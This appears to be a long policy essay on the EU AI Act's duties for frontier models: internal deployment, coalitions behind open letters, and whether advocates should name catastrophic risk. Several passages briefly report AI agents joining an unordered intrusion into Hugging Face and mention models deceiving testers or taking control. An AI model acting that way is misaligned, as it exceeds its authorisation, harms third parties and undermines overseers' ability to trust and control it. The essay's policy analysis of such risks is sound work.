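The AI Office can learn about a model early only if the AI Act applies early enough. Some of the riskiest uses may happen before a company sells a model, or with a model it never sells, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those uses.

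Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, thinks the Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. If so, it might not cover an incident in a controlled test either. Companies might agree on common safety standards, but Huijts warns that EU competition law could forbid an agreement that restricts innovation or keeps out new competitors.

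Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the question open but sets out a case for wider coverage. He works at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. One of his arguments runs as follows:

1. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere.
2. Article 3(11) says that this can include supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
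3. A developer that gives an unreleased coding assistant to its staff in Paris has therefore arguably put it into service, though no customer has ever used it.

Pistillo also considers cases where the user is in the EU or the system's output is used there. Either case might cover some work that a developer does in California.

The Article 55 duties apply to models, but "putting into service" applies to systems. The Act refers only to placing general-purpose models on the market. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the articles, partly closes this gap by treating a model as on the market if its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But it makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exception for a research assistant. A regulator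 could reply that an assistant writing much of the code for the next commercial model is essential to that product.

The Act also has two exceptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. On Pistillo's narrow reading, a company can test a new system without triggering the Act, but the Act applies once its staff start using the system for ordinary work, such as legal or personnel tasks.

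This could leave out the use of AI to design and train more capable AI, which is the use that most worries some safety researchers. The Code counts the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so it would be odd to make companies test for it only in models they sell. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by explicitly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Advocates could ask the EU for similar wording, but asking to amend the Act during a simplification programme might give opponents a chance to weaken it.

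The gap is smaller for models that do reach customers. Pistillo points out that under the Code, companies should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before it is sold. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company doing the same under the Code would need to manage the model's risks during those months. The hard cases are models that a company never plans to sell or hasn't yet decided whether to sell.

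The Commission is more confident in the law than Huijts is. Its Action Plan says the EU is entering the age of AI-powered cyberattacks "equipped", with laws that will withstand changes in technology and threats if the authorities implement them well. The Commission also promises to evaluate frontier models before release, but the plan does not explain what the AI Office would do about a model that its developer never releases. The plan was published before the agent incidents became public.

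### Defence uses and national security

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so Article 55 is a weak justification for a share of the defence budget. The rules for general-purpose models still apply to a model that a company sells to both banks and armies.

The European Commission plans to address the security risks of frontier models in defence and dual-use systems separately, through a working group with ENISA, the European Defence Agency and national governments. The group could learn from the AI Office's evaluations, but its creation would not require defence ministries to follow Article 55.

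The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so advocates who describe frontier-model duties as national-security measures may prompt governments to ask why a department in Brussels should be in charge. Arguments about cybersecurity and public safety are less likely to raise that objection because the EU already has laws in those areas.

### Early knowledge without legal duties

Governments can also learn about dangerous models without a law like the AI Act. The Record notes that the United Kingdom has no comparable law, yet governments that want to evaluate frontier models now look to its AI Security Institute. The Commission's own Action Plan cites the institute's finding that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete unaided has been doubling over months, not years.

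Germany has chosen a similar approach alongside EU law. The European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) reports that the country's National Security Council decided on 9 June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute. The institute will evaluate advanced models and keep the government informed about them, but will have no regulatory powers. A critic of Article 55 could cite both countries to argue that skilled evaluators matter more than legal duties.

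Skilled evaluators matter, but a government without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill. A developer may welcome testers when its model is safe and become less helpful when a bad result could delay a profitable release. The stronger argument for the duties is therefore that they let the AI Office require cooperation when companies no longer offer it voluntarily. The office also needs enough expertise to use that power.

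Early knowledge also has to reach someone who can act on it. Under the Action Plan, ENISA is to look into sharing more threat intelligence with AI companies, and the new evaluation capacity is meant to produce early warnings. The plan does not set out how the AI Office would pass a warning from a company's confidential report to a hospital or power company. Without such a procedure, the organisations at risk might not learn of a danger the AI Office already knew about.

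Speed matters because the European Commission expects open-source models to keep catching up with the frontier. A report on a restricted model can therefore serve as a forecast of what criminals will be able to do later. If open-source models are a year behind, a software supplier may have time to repair its most important products, but a three-month gap would leave little time after the report has passed through several offices.

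### Secrecy and a narrow focus on cyberattacks

Security officials have good reasons to keep some information secret. If the AI Office published the details of a flaw that a model had found in hospital software, attackers could exploit it before hospitals fixed it. This justifies delaying publication, but officials could use the same reasoning to keep a whole evaluation secret for years. Customers, researchers and Parliament would then have no way to judge whether a company or the AI Office had taken a risk seriously.

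The advocates' other requests conflict with this. Uuk wants the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations, and the trust argument depends on buyers being able to see which models are safer. A reasonable compromise would withhold the technical details of an attack but publish the general result, the safeguards and any disagreement between the company and its evaluators. Officials who regard the duties mainly as a source of intelligence might see little reason to publish even that.

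A focus on cyberattacks can also draw attention away from other dangers. The Action Plan briefly mentions biology as another area where people could misuse capable models, and does not discuss loss of control. That is understandable in a cybersecurity plan, but funding affects which experts the EU hires and which tests they develop. Network specialists may be excellent at measuring whether a model can break into a server but know little about whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

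The Hugging Face attack shows why the focus matters even within cybersecurity. A cyber specialist would ask how the agents got in and how to stop the next attempt. A researcher worried about loss of control would also ask why hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, and whether the same behaviour could appear in a task unrelated to hacking. Better network security could prevent a repeat without answering those further questions.

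## The coalitions behind the letters

The safety advocates were too few to defend the systemic-risk duties alone. In 2025 and 2026 some of them signed open letters to the Commission alongside human-rights groups, consumer organisations, academics and members of the European Parliament (MEPs). A signature shows only that the signatory accepted the text at the time, so the letters are better evidence of what the allies could agree on than of how closely they worked together.

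| Date | Sent to | Signatories | Demand | Leading argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 2025 | Henna Virkkunen | Eight negotiators of the AI Act: seven current or former MEPs, and Carme Artigas for the Council | Keep the assessment of risks to rights and democracy mandatory | The Code can't narrow what lawmakers agreed |
| March–April 2025 | Virkkunen | 16 organisations and individuals taking part in the Code | Put risks to rights and children on the mandatory list | Companies would otherwise choose which risks to examine |
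| 25 June 2025 | Ursula von der Leyen | More than 40 academics and organisations | Outside testing, a way to update the Code quickly, more AI Office staff | Companies were cutting safety tests while their models grew more capable |
| 9 July 2025 | Virkkunen and two other commissioners | 43 organisations and nine individuals, mostly academics | Don't delay or reopen the AI Act | No credible evidence supports deregulation |
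| 15 April 2026 | MEPs and national governments | 41 organisations and experts | Reject the AI Omnibus | It weakens protection and skipped proper procedure |
| Before 2 August 2026 | Von der Leyen and Virkkunen | Researchers, civil society groups and several MEPs | Use the new enforcement powers | The rules lose credibility without penalties |

Five organisations signed both the spring 2025 letter and the letter of 9 July. Four of them work on civil, digital or children's rights: ARTICLE 19, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the 5Rights Foundation. The fifth, The Future Society, is therefore the clearest link between the rights groups and the safety advocates. Pour Demain signed only the spring letter, and the Future of Life Institute signed neither.

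### The dispute over the Code's list of risks

The two letters of spring 2025 were about the third draft of the Code of Practice, which divided risks into two lists. A company that signed the Code would have to assess every risk on the main list, which included loss of control. It could choose whether to assess those on the second list, an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The second list included risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without consent.

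The negotiators, who ranged from the centre-right to the Greens, complained first. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported their alarm that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". They worried, for instance, that a developer's model might adopt extreme political positions or help a foreign government interfere in an election.

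The participants in the Code followed with their own letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, which answered three arguments for the optional list. The simplest was that companies would find the Code easier to follow if it resembled the safety frameworks they already used. The participants replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters had cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child abuse material. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. This reply also exposes a weakness in Caroli and Uuk's claim, made that July, that the duties mostly match existing practice. If existing practice decides what the rules cover, the rules will omit any risk that companies have ignored.

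Supporters of the draft also argued that harm to people's rights arises in the finished product, so the firm that builds the product should deal with it. The participants answered that the way a company trains and adjusts a model also affects these risks, and that the Act gives model makers duties regardless of what other firms must do. If a start-up builds a hiring tool on GPT-5 and the tool ranks women lower than men, the cause could be OpenAI's training text or the start-up's instruction to mark down career breaks. Only the firm responsible for each cause can change it, so a rule that covers just one firm would leave the other cause unaddressed.

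The legal argument was harder to answer. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A fairly weak model can give biased answers, so bias is arguably not specific to the most capable models, whereas help with making a pathogen is specific to them as long as only they can provide it.

The negotiators thought this reading confused two steps. A model's abilities or reach determine whether the rules apply to it. Once the rules apply, the provider must assess every kind of systemic risk in the definition, including risks to fundamental rights. The negotiators compared this with the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to examine a range of risks because of their size.

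They were well placed to explain what they had meant to agree, but a court would interpret the text they adopted, which contains both phrases. One way to reconcile the phrases is to consider scale. Bias in a small model may harm one firm's customers, but the same bias in a frontier model can reach users of all the thousands of products built on it, an effect no weaker model has.

### What the optional list meant for downstream firms

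The participants also warned, on economic grounds, that the draft would shift responsibility for assessing rights risks to downstream firms, although the Code was supposed to hold model makers accountable. Model makers could also withhold information from those firms about any optional risk they had chosen not to examine.

The argument about downstream costs is stronger for bias than for most of Article 55, because hiring software is high-risk under the AI Act and its maker has its own duties on discrimination. If OpenAI doesn't check the model for bias, the software's maker has to do more of the checking, with less information and no access to the training data. The rights groups therefore had a stronger claim than the safety advocates to be protecting small firms.

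### Where the allies' priorities differed

The safety groups Pour Demain and The Future Society signed the participants' letter, so the dispute did not set all safety advocates against all rights groups. They had their own reason to dislike the optional list. The participants pointed out that independent evaluators would look only at the risks a company had identified, and safety researchers have as much reason as civil-rights lawyers to object when a company decides which risks are evaluated.

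Still, the two sides worried about opposite failures. At least one supporter of stricter safety rules had feared that the EU would neglect existential risk. The rights groups faced a draft that required companies to consider the risk of loss of control but not of discrimination. Some critics of the AI companies also distrusted predictions of very advanced AI altogether, as MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) illustrates.

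Limited staff made the choice harder. Each risk on the mandatory list gives a company more tests to run and the AI Office more results to check. With a few dozen people to read the reports, the office might examine four risks properly but would do a poor job with ten. This is a practical reason to keep the list short, though it doesn't determine which risks belong on it.

### How the final Code settled the dispute

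The final Code, published in July 2025, gives the rights groups less than they asked for. A company must identify the systemic risks that its model could cause, and four kinds require special attention, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59*:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber abilities;
- harmful manipulation.

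Safety advocates kept the risks that mattered most to them. Harmful manipulation covers part of the negotiators' concern about elections, but discrimination and abusive images have no category of their own. A developer has to consider biological weapons, but whether it studies discrimination in the same depth depends much more on whether it concludes that discrimination by its model is a systemic risk.

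The Commission has since described the duties more broadly than the four categories suggest. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside loss of control and cyber offence among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. This broader description is close to the negotiators' reading of the law, and it would matter in practice if the AI Office rejected a company's risk assessment for leaving out discrimination.

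### The experts' letter of June 2025

The letter of 25 June brought together people who seldom appear in the same campaign. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind today's models, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who have both warned for years about losing control of AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist, also signed, and his background helped the letter appeal to a Commission preoccupied with growth.

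According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, the signatories made three requests:

1. Outside experts should have to test models that could pose a systemic risk, so that a company's wish to release quickly does not influence the result.
2. The Code should have a procedure for regular updates, and another for emergency changes when a large-scale threat is imminent.
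3. The AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people, and the office's wider team to 200, about the size of the team that enforces the Digital Services Act.

All three would have strengthened supervision, but the signatories defended them with arguments from nearly every part of the competitiveness debate, making the letter one of the most complete examples of the reframing. They told von der Leyen that most of the duties would apply to between five and fifteen companies and overlapped with what the industry already did. They also expected the Code to reduce companies' liability, give them legal certainty and encourage other firms to use AI.

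The letter's suggestion that the duties matched industry practice is hard to reconcile with its warning that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which signed the letter, quotes that warning. If it was true, the duties no longer matched industry practice as well as the signatories suggested. Complying would cost companies more than the letter implied, but there would also be more reason to have the duties.

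None of the letter's three requests was about rights, and accounts differ on how far it took up the rights groups' complaint. CADE reports that the whole coalition objected to making fundamental-rights assessments optional. CAIDP presents that objection as its own and credits the coalition only with the broader point that weaker rules would move the burden to start-ups and small companies.

Individual signatories could also support the same letter for quite different reasons. Catelijne Muller is president of ALLAI, the organisation from which the Future of Life Institute had borrowed its small-business argument in 2022. In ALLAI's *Open Letter* she rejected the "false narrative" that regulation stifles innovation and compared a good innovator to someone who designs a car with brakes. But her examples of what the rules prevent included mass surveillance by the police and social scoring, which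 other parts of the AI Act address.

A year later the Commission had not met the staffing request. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites an official who said the AI safety team had 38 people and the whole AI Office 145. The 38 extra posts that the Commission announced that summer still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with all of them, the safety team would have 76 people rather than 100. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission still faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

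### Why the alliance weakened after July 2025

The letter of 9 July came six days after the chief executives asked for a two-year pause. ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* explains that four organisations drafted the reply: ECNL itself, CDT Europe, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. The other signatories included Amnesty International, a disability forum and a public-service trade union. Of the main safety groups, only The Future Society signed.

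The signatories treated the AI Act as a single achievement and opposed any change to it. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) contains little about severe harm from frontier models, but following its advice would have left Article 55 unchanged. They also adapted to the new agenda by describing the protection of consumers and fundamental rights as Europe's "real competitive advantage". They offered no evidence that such protection makes European companies more competitive, though they reasonably asked for evidence from those who wanted to deregulate.

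They had a practical reason to oppose even "targeted" changes to the AI Act, since agreeing to one small amendment might lead to others. In their view, the Commission's first simplification package, which began with sustainability reporting, had gone far beyond its stated aim and undermined the laws it was supposed to simplify.

The rights groups judged the Code of Practice much more harshly than the experts, who two weeks earlier had called it proportionate and carefully made. The groups wrote that industry had heavily influenced it and mentioned a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, about a conflict of interest at the AI Office. The Future Society signed this letter too, and one of its staff, Amin Oueslati, had just accused American companies of weakening the Code.

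The alliance held together because a pause would have delayed the rules each group cared about. The AI Omnibus removed that common threat by delaying the high-risk rules but not the model rules, so safety advocates had far less to lose from it than rights groups did.

The rights groups' letter of April 2026 followed the new division. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) counts 41 organisations and experts behind the call to reject the Omnibus. Twenty of the organisations had also signed in July 2025, but none of the main safety groups had joined. The complaints in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* were all about the high-risk rules and how the EU was changing them:

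- The Commission had produced no impact assessment and held no adequate consultation.
- It wanted to drop a duty to register certain systems in a public EU database. Parliament and the governments restored the duty but left out some of the information.
- Bodies that protect fundamental rights would find it harder to get documents directly from companies and public institutions.
- Parliament's changes would weaken safeguards for medical AI.

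The delay could also do lasting damage, because the Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when its rules start, unless their makers change them significantly. Laura Caroli gave an example in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). A company that sells a recruitment tool before December 2027 may never have to comply. Caroli had also defended the model rules with Uuk, so some individuals continued to defend both parts of the law after the organisations had diverged.

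A safety group's absence from a list of signatories doesn't prove that it was indifferent. A group with eight employees can't follow every amendment, and the organisers may not have asked it to sign. Rights groups did not drop the model duties either. *Keep AI Act National Implementation On Track*, epicenter.works' appeal to Virkkunen and heads of government, lists these duties among the provisions already in force. But the rights groups had defended the whole Act when the model rules were at risk, and the main safety groups were missing from the signatories when the high-risk rules were threatened. If someone proposes to weaken Article 55 next, that history may make it harder to collect 43 signatures.

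### The letter asking for enforcement

By summer 2026 the duties had survived, so researchers and civil society organisations asked von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the Commission's new powers over systemic-risk models "with confidence and resolve". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, signed with Stuart Russell and several MEPs, according to CERNAI, whose director, Federico Faroldi, also signed.

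The letter's main argument was that companies would take the rules seriously only if the Commission imposed penalties in appropriate cases. This was more direct than the economic case of June 2025. It was also riskier, because the Commission had recently announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, and President Trump had replied that the EU would pay "a very big price".

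SaferAI was one of the organisations behind the appeal. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, so the authors wanted their request on record before the first decisions. She advised the AI Office to concentrate its small staff on the few developers with the most capable models. She said cyber risks might be a good place to start, but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible accident had happened.

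That is sensible advice for an office worried mainly about severe harm, but it has a drawback for the rights groups. A less advanced model with millions of users could do more to spread discrimination than the most advanced one, and an office that follows Touzet's order of priorities would reach it later.

Some politicians have taken up both concerns. Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky signed the negotiators' letter about rights, and in September 2025 they joined an international call for "red lines" that no use of AI may cross, as Euronews reported.

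### Small-business groups as partial allies

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance supports the duties on model makers but has asked for a delay to other parts of the Act. Its joint letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, covers only the high-risk rules, whereas the chief executives wanted to pause both those and the model rules.

The alliance asked the Commission to wait until at least August 2027, and in any case until six months after the technical standards, official guidance and regulatory sandboxes were working. Standards matter to small firms because they turn a general legal duty into steps that an engineer can follow. The alliance gave these figures for how far preparations had got:

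| What companies need | Ready | Total expected |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | 15 | 45 |
| Member states with a working sandbox | 1 | 27 |
| Member states with designated market surveillance authorities | 8 | 27 |

A large company can hire lawyers to guess what an unfinished rule will mean, but a firm with 20 employees could have to redesign its only product if it guesses wrong. Developers of frontier models don't face this problem because they have a finished Code of Practice and deal with a single regulator.

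The rights groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same missing standards. In July 2025 they argued that companies were mainly responsible for the delay, so industry shouldn't gain extra time from it. This argument is stronger against the large companies that help lead the standards work than against small firms waiting for the result. The Omnibus eventually gave most companies until December 2027, four months longer than the alliance's minimum.

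The alliance's positions are consistent if the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are considered separately from its rules for high-risk systems. It opposed leaving general-purpose models out of the law because small firms would then have had to be responsible for their suppliers, and it wanted the high-risk rules postponed because small firms weren't ready for them. Small software companies that depend on foreign models also have their own reasons to want oversight of the developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the alliance complained that Europe's response to the first recorded autonomous intrusion had been "silence".

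Safety advocates can therefore count on the alliance when they defend duties for large suppliers, but not when rules apply to its members. The alliance also doesn't represent every small developer. ACT | The App Association had objected that the draft Code's testing standards were too demanding for small companies. The two groups are divided less by size than by position in the market, since the duties benefit firms that buy models but would have to be met by any firm that hopes to train a very large one.

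### Access to the Commission

Business groups took part in 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 and NGOs in 16 per cent, according to an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl that Soares cites. The safety advocates' meetings are a small part of that 16 per cent, which also includes meetings with environmental, consumer and human-rights organisations.

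Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and Corporate Europe Observatory signed the July 2025 letter, so neither is neutral. Counting meetings also gives a courtesy call the same weight as a detailed discussion of Article 55. And officials have good reason to ask the people who fill in a form whether it is too long.

The groups' examples are more telling than the percentages. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory described one consultation on AI policy with 11 or 12 participants, only one of them from civil society. At a "Reality Check", a meeting about how rules work in practice, the organisers used an electronic poll to ask which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". Organisers can use such a poll to identify real costs, but not to learn what a provision prevents, because they haven't asked participants about that and few would know.

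The drafting of the Code was more open. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI safety experts and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). But model makers had more workshops with the drafters, a stronger form of access than sending comments. The civil society participants also believed the experts chairing the process were under "huge pressure" to cut the Code down so that as many companies as possible would sign. Nemitz and Oueslati gave the same warning in June.

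### The advocates' own funding and influence

Critics can ask similar questions about the safety groups. The Future of Life Institute depends on one foundation and has helped fund The Future Society. Both organisations come from the United States, which is awkward for a movement that objects to American influence on European law. Some advocates also helped write the Code, which gives some support to Meyers's complaint about civil society's role in it.

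The advocates have a financial interest in the debate, although the usual reply is that they have nothing to sell. Their jobs depend on donors who consider severe harm from AI an urgent problem, and an organisation that came to think the problem was exaggerated might lose its funding. Unlike OpenAI and Google, though, a think tank would not save money if the EU weakened Article 55.

Disclosure is a better answer, because the institute's main donor and The Future Society's largest contributors appear in public registers, so officials and journalists can take them into account. The industry also spends far more on lobbying than The Future Society's budget, so a critic who worries about that budget should worry more about the industry's spending.

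A long list of signatures proves less when the signatories share funding. If two organisations depend on the same donor, or 39 sign a text that four others wrote, an official shouldn't count each name as a separate judgement. This objection applies less to the negotiators' letter, because its eight signatories came from rival parties and institutions and had negotiated the law they were defending.

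Money may have a subtler effect on which dangers receive attention. A foundation that cares most about catastrophe will pay for experts on loss of control, and those experts will be available when the Commission needs someone to draft a list of risks. Specialists in discrimination need comparable support to spend months on the technical details of a Code. If they don't have it, a shorter list of risks can be adopted before anyone has argued for it.

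## The disagreement over naming catastrophic risk

Safety advocates who meet Commission officials have to decide how much to say about the worst dangers. They could say openly that advanced AI might kill very many people or escape human control, or they could argue for the same rule on the grounds that it builds trust, gives companies legal certainty or helps hospitals resist hackers. Advocates who agree on every duty in Article 55 can still disagree about this choice, because it depends on what persuades officials and how frank advocates ought to be with them.

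Restraint, in this sense, means leading with other reasons the advocate also believes, without denying the danger. A group can also take a middle course by writing about "loss of control" as a technical risk and not mentioning extinction.

### What the groups say in public and to officials

ControlAI, which briefs legislators in Britain and several other countries, is among the most outspoken groups. Its *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* describes telling hundreds of lawmakers "without mincing words" about the risk of extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The group wants governments to stop anyone from developing it. PauseAI, a protest movement, also names extinction when it calls for a halt.

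The Future of Life Institute is a more useful case because it campaigns worldwide and works on the AI Act in Brussels. In March 2023 it published an open letter in which it asked companies to pause training the most powerful systems for six months and warned that people could lose control of their civilisation. Its papers for EU officials also named catastrophic dangers in 2023 and 2024, but by April 2026 the fear of losing control appeared mainly in the papers' technical points.

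The institute's recent texts for officials are therefore calmer than its global campaign, but it hasn't hidden its fears from them. Some of the difference comes from the type of text, since comments on inspection procedures rarely open with warnings about the end of civilisation. Officials can also read about the institute's concern with extreme risks on its website.

Other Brussels groups have named the danger too, as SaferAI's policy lead did when she asked the AI Office not to neglect loss of control. No public dispute between the groups over this question is on record, and the argument takes place mostly in essays and forum posts about AI policy in general. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, comes closest to attacking the Brussels style. Alfour, who designed ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators directly, thinks most politicians have never heard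 of extinction risk from AI. He thinks most policy organisations and think tanks act as if politicians had heard the argument and needed persuading, and so worry too much about respectability and the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people accept in public debate.

### The case for restraint

Advocates have a practical reason to avoid naming catastrophic risk. An official who drafts a rule has to defend it to colleagues in other departments, and after 2024 many of those colleagues were judging digital law by its effect on growth. Officials can tell each other that a rule gives companies legal certainty without much explanation, but they have to defend the claim that it may prevent human extinction each time they pass it on, often after hearing the argument only once.

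Extreme claims can also damage an advocate's credibility. Suppose an official asks three experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe and hears 1 per cent, 10 per cent and 50 per cent. The official may reasonably conclude that nobody knows, and then drop the subject, although the uncertainty doesn't justify dropping it. People who work in regulation and know a little about the debate sometimes become more sceptical because specialists can't agree on probabilities, timelines or even definitions.

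Predictions with dates carry a further risk. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, relaying a Telegraph report, quotes Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, as seeing a high risk that AI would take control within three years. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, officials will remember the forecast and might discount later warnings, even though the risk may still have been high.

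Some advocates of restraint have no interest in talking about growth. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, appeals instead to the democratic principle that everyone should have a say in decisions that bind everyone. Its author complains that only one side has turned up organised at every stage, and cites the "slimmed-down Act in Brussels" as one result. This argument can reach people who think extinction is far-fetched but dislike the idea of a few companies deciding how they will live and work. The title's advice covers only the first sentence, so an advocate could follow it and still bring up extinction later in the meeting.

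Restraint in naming catastrophic risk is easiest to defend when the rule works regardless of the reasons given for it. The Center for AI Safety noted that loss of control is one of the four systemic risks that need special attention under the final Code of Practice. A company that signed the safety chapter must assess that risk, and add safeguards if it is unacceptable, even if its executives think talk of extinction is nonsense.

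The Code doesn't prove that staying silent about catastrophic risk works, though. Loss of control was included because somebody proposed it to the drafters and argued for it. It was already on the mandatory list in the third draft, when rights groups were complaining that discrimination was not. Safety advocates spoke candidly about the danger in a technical setting and didn't need a public campaign about extinction.

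### The case for candour

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, another forum essay, argues for candour about catastrophic risk on the grounds that policymakers have heard too little about it. The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about the subject, and thinks this is the main reason they aren't worried. Of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, the essay reports, only one mentions "takeover" and at most 15, under 1 per cent, explicitly mention existential risk. The author blames organisations that censor themselves and funders who treat repeating a message as a waste.

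The estimate about policymakers is a guess, and a count of words can miss a submission that calls the same danger by another name. But the count does suggest that an official who read all the submissions would think hardly anyone considers this risk important, even though each organisation may have had a good reason to leave it out.

If advocates argue only from reasons other than catastrophic risk, a rule may also lose support when those reasons weaken. The sovereignty argument would be much weaker if Washington and Brussels began testing models together. The trust argument already has a problem, since AI use in Europe grew quickly before anyone could enforce the model duties. An official who kept Article 55 for one of these reasons would have no reason to defend it once that argument weakened.

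The reasons advocates give for a rule also shape how officials apply it. The AI Office can't examine every risk with equal care. If its managers have heard about legal certainty and cyberattacks but never about models that deceive their testers, they are unlikely to hire someone who can detect deception. The same problem can begin earlier, when advocates draft a proposal around what they think politicians will accept. Someone who believes that superintelligence could be fatal, but thinks a minister won't listen to anything more extreme than biological weapons, may end up with a good law on biological weapons that doesn't address superintelligence.

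Advocates of speaking frankly about catastrophic risk also dispute that doing so damages credibility. *AI pause governance advocacy might be net negative* argues that when policymakers ask for an explanation, playing down existential risk makes them less worried and more dismissive. This is plausible for officials who have already heard the warnings elsewhere, because they would assume that the danger is small if the specialists sounded relaxed.

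The last argument is about trust. An official who hears a group talk about legal certainty in a meeting and then reads about extinction on its website may wonder what else the group left out. The official could then treat all of the group's later arguments as pretexts, even sound ones.

Defenders of restraint can answer that people often choose among true reasons. A doctor may advise one patient to quit smoking to prevent cancer and another to quit to save money, without deceiving either. Geoffrey Hinton signed the experts' letter of June 2025, which argued from legal certainty and adoption, but he also warns in public that AI could destroy humanity, so he is not hiding his views. The objection about trust applies to advocates who would be embarrassed if an official read their group's other publications, and groups can avoid that by publishing what they think.

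The argument about fading reasons is harder for them to answer. They can reply that advocates can replace a weakened reason with a new one, as the Brussels groups did after the Draghi report. But this works only if the advocates are involved when officials reconsider the rule, and most of these groups have very few staff.

### What ControlAI's briefings show

ControlAI offers the best evidence on how legislators react to frank warnings. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Slightly more than a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's later *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports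 that some lawmakers later raised superintelligence in debates, though many had not known about the subject a year earlier.

Some of this support led to a legislative proposal. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, that would create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. ControlAI's roughly 50,000 British subscribers had also sent more than 10,000 emails as part of its campaigns. Citizens seem unlikely to write in such numbers about legal certainty for model evaluators, so speaking openly about catastrophic risk probably works better when a campaign needs the public.

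These results count against the fear that politicians will laugh at the subject. They are weaker evidence on whether candour leads to rules. Parliament had not yet considered the amendment when the assessment appeared, and an MP risks little by signing a statement. The politicians who agreed to a briefing were probably more open to the subject than those who declined. The EU, where advocates mostly wrote technical papers, has binding duties on frontier models, while Britain has no comparable law. The two differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that restraint works better, but it is a reason to hesitate before using ControlAI's method in Brussels on the strength of its meetings alone.

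ControlAI also relies less exclusively on warnings of extinction than its reputation suggests. The amendment presents superintelligence to legislators as a threat to national security, which is one of the arguments the Brussels groups use.

### Critics who think the danger is hype

Some critics would rather policymakers did not rely on catastrophic predictions. In a budget speech in May 2025, President von der Leyen said AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year". In November, more than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, they also wanted the Commission to check the marketing claims of AI products carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. The scientists wrote in their letter that the Commission had relied on remarks by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and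 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

The Commission denied predicting human-level AI for the following year. A spokesperson said that progress was faster than in older forecasts, and that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios". That is a sensible way to plan, but the spokesperson was defending a more cautious statement than the one von der Leyen made.

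More than 200 scientists and scholars had signed the letter by the time Kris Shrishak and Abeba Birhane explained the critics' fears in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). They pointed out that the Commission, in its AI Continent plan, expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They linked such speculation to public spending on AI tools, the environmental impact of data centres and an "AI first" policy of asking organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions.

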